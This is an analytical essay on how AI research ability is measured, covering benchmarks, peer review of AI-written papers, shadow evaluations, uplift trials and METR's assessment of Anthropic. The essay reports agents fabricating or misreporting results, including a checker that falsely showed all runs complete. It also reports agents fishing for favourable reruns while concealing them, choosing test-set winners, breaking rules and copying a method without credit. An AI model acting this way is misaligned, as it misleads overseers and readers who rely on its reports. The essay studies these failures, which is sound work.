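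Claude Fable 5 did little better than chance on TASTE, while its successor, Fable 5.1, scored above the best experts on TasteVal. The models and fields differ, but so do the tasks. A model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal sees the result and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it must recognize the better proposal from the text, without feedback. SnyderBench found a similar split in political science, where new models became good at designing studies before most of them were good at choosing questions.

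A low score on TASTE could also mean that the model is right and the researchers are wrong. When Si and colleagues had people carry out research ideas, experts' earlier ratings of those ideas predicted the results poorly. Funding the proposals on which models and researchers disagree most could show who is right, but the studies might take months, and someone would then have to decide which studies had taught the field more.

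METR has also begun to test judgement. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks in their update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

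Models could be improving even if none of their designs is useful yet. If researchers rate designs from 0 to 10 and would use only those that score at least 7, the average rating could rise from 2 to 4 while the number of useful designs stays at zero. A laboratory that wants to hand over the work would care about the number of useful designs, while a forecaster would learn more from the ratings. Whether a design is useful also depends on who is judging it. METR specialises in designing evaluations, so its staff might have no use for a proposal that would help a less experienced group.

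Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgement because it requires several decisions that TasteVal fixes in advance. The model has to decide which ability is worth measuring and what would count as evidence of it, and anticipate how an agent might cheat. METR's staff could also use the resulting evaluation. However, the scores depend on a small group of people with shared views about what makes an evaluation good.

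The philosophical task involves no experiments, so a model cannot use feedback to correct a poor judgement. METR (2026) used a similar task, based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. No experiment can confirm such a rating, so people have to provide the standard, and their disagreements limit how well a model can score. Judging arguments is still relevant to science because researchers often have to decide whether a conclusion follows from the evidence before they know whether it is true. The agents in the shadow evaluations did this badly.

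Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America. The article also gives a reason to expect uneven progress. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Gains on tasks with quick feedback, including those in TasteVal, may therefore carry over only partly to the rest of research.

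### What a test of research judgement would need

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure and then measure only that. Research judgement is too broad to be a single target. A model might be good at choosing the next experiment, careless about chance variation and poor at choosing problems, so a test should score these skills separately. TasteVal's transcripts already contain some of the evidence for this, such as how often a researcher adopts an improvement that disappears when the experiment is repeated.

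A test would also have to show what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently. Designers could give a model the records of a real project up to a decision the scientists faced, and ask it what to do next. But the rest of the records show only how the scientists' own choice turned out. If they spent a year studying scanners and found something, a model's suggestion to study patients' ages instead might have been wrong, or might have saved them six months. The designers would have to pursue both options to find out.

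In some fields, agents have made it affordable to test a researcher's choice of projects by carrying out all the options. Suppose a researcher must choose three of ten possible projects, each about as large as a TasteVal task. The benchmark's designers could have an agent attempt each project six times, then check whether the researcher's three choices were among the best. At $282 per run, this would cost about $17,000, compared with about $274,000 for using three experts per project. However, a project might fail only because the agent was bad at it.

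The test would need far more tasks than TasteVal has. If new tasks varied as much as the existing ones, 32 tasks would shrink the interval for Opus 5.5 from 1.15–4.37 to roughly 1.6–3.2. The extra human runs alone would cost about $660,000, at three experts per task. Some tasks should have no scoring rule, and experts should attempt them under the same conditions as the models, because the TasteVal experiment could not separate the difficulty of working without a rule from the models' own weaknesses.

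Few designers will pay for all this. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post about AI progress, notes that tests of hard-to-check work are practical at scale only with compromises, such as using imperfect model judges or counting how many human answers a model recovers. It suggests that most researchers probably rely instead on daily experience with models. For example, they ask a model to design an experiment and often find that the design needs major changes. Such experience covers real problems that no benchmark includes, but people may remember striking failures better than successes, and they seldom ask a colleague to do the same task for comparison.

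Choices among problems also can't be measured in a common unit like GPU hours, so experts would have to compare the results. Completed work would at least give them much more evidence than a proposal does.

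## Grading whole research papers written by AI

A finished paper gives graders far more evidence than a proposal does, and writing a paper requires an agent to carry out nearly every stage of research. Scientists already judge papers through peer review, so some developers have tested their AI research systems by submitting the systems' papers for review.

### Peer review as a test

In blind peer review, several researchers in the field read a paper without knowing who wrote it, score it, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper hold it to the same standard as human work.

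Kirgis and colleagues describe two systems that passed this test in 2025. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes a short paper. Its developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at the AI conference ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Zochi, from the company Intology, produced a paper on getting chatbots to break their safety rules. The language-processing conference ACL accepted it for its main proceedings, which are usually harder to get into than a workshop.

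People helped with Zochi's paper, though accounts differ on how much. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes a larger role, in which experts had to check Zochi's work before the experiments, before the writing and again at the end. The paper's acceptance therefore doesn't show what Zochi could do alone.

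Acceptance is a noisy signal of quality even for papers written by people. In an experiment that NeurIPS ran in 2014 and repeated in 2021, two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

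Two committees that disagree on about a quarter of papers can still each reject half of what the other accepted, because most of their agreement is on rejections. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and only 12 are on both lists, they disagree on 24 papers. Two committees that each picked 24 papers at random would disagree on about 36. Peer review is clearly better than random selection, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

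Reviewers also have little time. Submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast that papers often go to reviewers who are inexperienced or work in a different area. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line.

Selective reporting is a larger problem. AI systems can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If each paper has a chance *p* of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* submissions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

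| Papers submitted | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% |

If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance to announce, even though eight will be rejected on average. If the chance is only 5% per paper, a developer who submits 30 will still probably get at least one accepted.

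Sakana's result is more informative because the number of submissions is public. But one acceptance in three tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. In a better test, the developers would announce the number of submissions in advance, then report every decision and how many drafts they discarded when choosing which to submit.

### Errors that a finished paper hides

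Reviewers usually see only the paper, and some errors don't show up in it. Luo and colleagues looked for four such errors in AI Scientist-v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. The data are sequences of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape", determines which are correct.

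The first error is choosing convenient test data. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets without knowing how difficult each one was. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the instructions left the scores out. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

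Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong to catch systems that train on their test data. A system that doesn't do this should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems they tested had trained on the test data, but AI Scientist-v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes omitted this.

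The researchers also gave the systems two equally valid measures of success and arranged for one to look worse. They found no sign that either system reported only the flattering one, although the order of the measures in the instructions affected which one the systems chose.

The last error is picking the experiment that happens to have the best test result. Researchers are supposed to choose a method using other data and then run the final test once, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in development had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. A reader of the resulting paper would see one successful experiment and not know about the other four.

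Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these errors. For each type of error, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it, and planted some of the rarer errors by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing. With the code and the logs of each run, it classified 74% correctly.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten contained a given error, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have it. The researchers tested one small model from 2025 and no human reviewers, so a better auditor might find more in the papers themselves. But if a paper leaves out four discarded experiments, even an excellent reviewer may be unable to discover them.

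Papers written by AI may also contain invented results. In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, agents write whole machine learning papers. According to *Into the Unknown*, its creators found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents.

### Shadow evaluations

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues avoid several of these problems. The graders know the subject extremely well, the researchers keep a log of every run, and the agent can't look up the answer because the original paper is not yet public.

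The researchers used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether a chatbot's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the numbers the model learned in training. The other, led by a researcher at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

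The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they considered sufficient. Each agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had $3,000 of model credit, separate GPU credit, and internet access. The original deadline was five days, but the agents' own AI reviewer rated both drafts a weak reject, so the researchers gave them a sixth day to improve the work. The researchers also asked the agents to rewrite the drafts, which were almost unreadable.

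The authors then graded the papers on the scales that conference reviewers use.

| | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The overall scores mean "reject" and "strong reject". Both reviewers found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the human teams' own, so a poor starting point does not explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues trace them to five weaknesses that appeared later in the work.

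1. **Judging what a good paper needs.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then treated the results as important findings.
2. **Solving problems creatively.** When a hypothesis failed, the next one was usually less ambitious. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".
3. **Starting again.** The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, and spent the rest of the run defending its conclusion that no approach of the kind could work.
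4. **Using time and money.** The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
5. **Following instructions.** Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had a $60 credit for the best reviewing tool available, but only one used it.

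The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on an error they couldn't fix. The same group's median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

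The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. For example, Africa complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review included the same criticism. But the AI reviews listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents treated both as equally important.

If AI reviewers can recognize good research more reliably than agents can produce it, companies could use their verdicts to train better agents. These two papers can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both.

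### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The graders had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which they might have preferred. They are also coauthors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed.

In reply, the team points out that the papers were unambiguously poor, and has released the reviews and many of the materials so others can check. Several of the criticisms of the papers don't depend on taste. For example, the detector agent's method scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Bias probably didn't cause these two papers to fail, but it could easily matter for a paper close to the threshold.

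A human comparison would help more, but Kirgis and colleagues did not grade a paper that a human researcher had written on the same question in six days. A person with so little time might also have received a 2, in which case the scores would reflect the deadline more than the agent's ability. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budget unused and the main objections concerned the agents' judgement.

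Two papers are also too few to estimate reliably from scores alone how often agents would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The logs are more useful, because similar failures appeared in all five runs (two trial runs, the two main runs and a later repeat). But all five used the same two questions, which the team chose to represent work at the level of a leading conference. Agents might do better on more routine research.

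The scaffold could also have caused some of the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working context. According to a *Nature* news report that the Chinese site Huxiu republished, an outside expert thought a scaffold with stricter controls would solve some of the problems.

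To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to work with, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone was to blame, but a scaffold designed for research might still do better. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same mistake the research agents made.

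The instructions may also have contributed to the detector agent's claim that no solution exists, because they required each agent to produce a paper and did not allow it to report that it had failed.

### Conditions written in advance

Graders who set their conditions before any AI paper exists can't raise the standard after seeing one. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, agents write follow-ups to published papers, and graders set their conditions in advance. Ten scientists supplied 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science.

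Each scientist described a follow-up in two or three sentences. Claude Opus 5 expanded the description into detailed instructions and a rubric, and the scientists corrected both. They made 112 edits, often to remove vagueness. One rubric had required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. After the edit, the best outcome required the new method to match the older methods' final accuracy with no more than half as many measurements on at least four of the five functions.

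A paper must pass three checks. It must report honestly what the agent did, include everything the instructions require, and meet the scientist's conditions for success. The table covers six of the nine agents and shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed.

| Agent | Honest | Complete | Met the scientist's conditions | Average share of rubric items met, excluding honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
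| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44% |

Among the 114 papers that failed the honesty check, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of these errors may have been accidents. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that used the program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and Fable accepted the result.

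These results seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.8. On *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of the same model's papers failed the honesty check. But Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more compelling, while the honesty check also covers careless mismatches. The main agent in the shadow evaluations also had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the final draft.

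The rule that a paper must meet every condition partly explains the zero. If a rubric had 30 conditions and a paper had an independent 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 0.5% of the time. Even with a 97% chance on each, it would fail more often than not. Some of the conditions concern record-keeping, and 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan or the log of each training run. A scientist might forgive that in a paper with an important result.

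But the agents made more than clerical mistakes. Of the graded papers, 120 broke requirements about the method, 104 had inadequate analysis and 83 missed the scientific targets the scientist had set. Under a looser rule that required papers to meet 90% of the items in each check, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's conditions in four of its 15 papers.

GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best results, was also the judge for *Into the Unknown*, so it graded its own work. *Into the Unknown* checked the judge by asking the scientists to comment on papers by three other models. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. However, no paper passed, so this check can't show whether the judge would recognize a successful one.

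The rubrics captured scientific merit less well. They covered 75% of the scientists' criticisms of quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had led to the new method. The judge had praised the same passages for engaging with the literature.

### How much zero out of 135 rules out

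A system that succeeds occasionally can still fail many times in a row, so zero successes doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 135, the limit is 2.2%. On this calculation, agents would succeed at most about one time in 45.

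The attempts are not independent, however, because nine agents worked on each problem. Some problems may be too hard for all nine, or have a condition that none of them could meet. In the extreme case, where all nine agents succeed or fail together on each problem, eight of the nine attempts add no information. The effective sample size is then 15, the number of problems, and the limit rises to 18%.

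The real situation is probably between these two cases. If *r* is the correlation between two agents' results on the same problem, the 135 attempts are equivalent to about 135 / (1 + 8*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, that would be about 40 attempts, which gives a limit of 7%. Nobody can estimate *r* from these results because no attempt succeeded.

The upper limit on any one agent's success rate is 18%, however correlated the agents' results are. GPT-6 Astra made 15 attempts, and the failures of weaker models are little evidence of how often it would succeed. The limit could be higher, because some scientists contributed more than one problem, and a strict scientist is likely to be strict each time. If we treat the ten scientists as the sample instead of the 15 attempts, the limit is 26%.

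These limits apply only to similar problems under the same strict rule. An 18% success rate would be far too low for a laboratory that wanted to hand over its research, but it might be very useful to one that could quickly spot the successes.

### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval combines a whole research project with a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports its first results. Agents must invent a technique for training language models further, and the evaluators compare the gain it produces with the gain from a technique people have already published. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

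An agent's score is its improvement over the baseline as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. An agent whose idea differs from SDPO but works equally well gets full credit.

Owen and Bye gave 3,000 GPU hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, with no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably, and some of the gain came from breaking the rules. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% when they compared results after similar training times and excluded the part that broke the rules. Even that seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable's technique produced no improvement.

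Both models claimed more than their experiments supported, because they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. This makes even a useless method look better. With ten repeats, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one by luck alone. The models' notes show that they knew this, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

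A program could compute the scores, but people had to read the transcripts to find the reruns and copied ideas. InnovationEval is therefore closer to an expert review than its single percentage suggests. It also covers only one published technique so far. Fable 5's score may be too low because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

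Before Owen and Bye finished writing up the results, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the supplied code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 in a separate run with the paper's full text.

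These later runs cast some doubt on the finding that agents have mastered the engineering, though they don't measure invention. In the shadow evaluations, agents could keep hundreds of experiments running without help. In the later runs, they failed a harder test of execution, which was to make a known method work as well as its inventors did.

### Which models the studies tested

All these studies are recent, but newer models have already appeared.

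| Study | Models or systems tested |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, with language models from 2025 or earlier |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the repeat |
| *Into the Unknown* | Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably knew the answer |

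None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared in late November. The three studies from 2026 did not report results for any Google model.

Newer models might well do better. Leaving out honesty, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 met 60% of the rubric items on *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5 met 67%, and Opus 5.5 met 80%. No papers by Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 passed on honesty, but four by Opus 5.5 did. If this progress continues, agents may soon write papers that are honest and complete, and the result would then depend on the scientists' own conditions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but all three models already have successors.

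## Measuring what AI adds to real research

Agents still write poor papers when they work alone, but a researcher can choose the experiments, have an agent write the code, and then check the results. An agent that can't finish a project may still halve the time a person needs, and a score for the agent's solo work would not reflect this. Evaluators can instead measure uplift, which is how much people's work improves when they use AI.

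Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of AI's role in AI research, including randomized trials, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend combining several with different weaknesses.

### Trials with and without AI

The most direct method is to choose at random which tasks people can use AI for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 programmers and 246 tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. The figure is out of date because the tools are from early 2025, but the trial showed that AI can slow people down.

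METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one in August 2025 but soon had problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If, for example, half of all developers worked three times as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast, and everyone in the faster group refused, the trial would find a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

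METR (2026) also learned from interviews and surveys that some participants chose different tasks when they had AI. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. A researcher who would never spend ten hours building an interactive chart might ask an agent for one and have it in 15 minutes. That is a fortyfold speed-up, but if the chart is worth only half an hour of the researcher's time, the gain in value is small.

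### METR's pilot with two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a design that avoids some of these problems. The researchers randomly assign each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody has to work without AI. Because everyone has the same task, participants can't switch to work that suits their model.

The task was to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model gave a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4).

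This speed-up is relative to an older model, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI, but the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 sped people up. It also counted only the hours when people were active. An agent that works for longer without supervision could save its user time without finishing the project any sooner.

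A model can also save people a lot of time while improving the result only slightly. Suppose the original script takes 60 minutes to run, and people with Opus 4.6 cut that to 30 minutes after eight hours of work. If people with Fable 5 reach 30 minutes after 4.4 hours and then can't get below 29, they have worked 1.8 times as fast, but their final script is only 3% faster than the other group's.

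The choice of task is the main limit on what the pilot can show. Running time is well suited to hill-climbing, and METR had already chosen the problem and defined success, so the pilot gives little evidence about research in which people have to do both themselves. With only one task, it also can't show how much the speed-up varies between tasks. METR's two researchers, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, present the pilot as a test of the method.

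Ordinary work may not speed up as much. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of the affected developers went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the amount of code developers merged into their projects barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference than the choice of model.

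This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in the pilot, and people may need more than a few weeks to change how much work they take on. Merging also depends on reviewers, who may not work faster when the programmer has a better model.

### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

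Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase means for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of his economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He notes that others at METR disagree. One reader commented on Kwa's post that they test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. Much of the extra code may therefore go into ideas that people would previously have rejected without testing them.

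Surveys cover more of the job, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gains were that large. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

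Respondents may mean different things by the same figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, strictly defines a fourfold speed-up. The company would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having its technical staff work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI.

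### The assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had much more evidence for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of evidence, which also includes scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of AI's effect on speed, and forecasts for a future model.

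METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the following estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
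|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

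An assessment of real research thus depends, at least in public, on benchmark scores. The index measures what Anthropic's research produced, which is more informative than counting code. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the index measures this product mainly on tasks with clear answers. If models improved quickly on these tasks and slowly on others, the index would exaggerate the overall pace of improvement.

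METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

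Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said rival companies could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have reached a different conclusion from it.

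According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. He found the acceleration unsurprising and thinks the hidden evidence probably strengthens the case. But he notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. He thinks the scores of unreleased models made this view untenable, but outsiders can't test those models.

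The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is compatible with either position.

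Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

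### Who found the enzymes?

Separating the contributions of people and AI to a single discovery can be just as hard. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with discovering a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and occur beside rows of repeated DNA. Anthropic compared this layout to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

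Anthropic says about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds that human scientists do all the physical work in the company's laboratory. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

A team at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

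According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If both claims are true, the Copenhagen data did not reach the agents through training or through the biology team. But this doesn't answer Mestre's main suspicion, because Anthropic's scientists could have steered the agents towards promising enzymes without knowing about the Copenhagen work.

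"High-level direction" could mean asking for anything unusual in viral DNA or asking for reverse transcriptases near repeated sequences. In the second case, people would have supplied much of the idea, and the agents would have carried out a very large search. The full instructions and logs would help settle which it was. Anthropic could also have biologists who don't know the result write several sets of instructions, from vague to specific, and then test which ones lead new agents to the enzymes.

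Even with a complete record, the credit might be hard to divide. If the agents would have missed the enzymes without a biologist's hint, and the biologist could not have searched the databases without the agents, then both were essential to the discovery.

The Copenhagen team's earlier discovery matters more for assessing AI's contribution to biology than for assessing AI's ability. If the agents really found the enzymes with little guidance, their research was impressive even though they weren't first. But if the Copenhagen team would have published six months later anyway, biology gained only six months. Measuring uplift requires estimating what would have happened without AI. Here, the rival team's unpublished work provides some evidence, but no such evidence exists for most discoveries.

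### Amdahl's law

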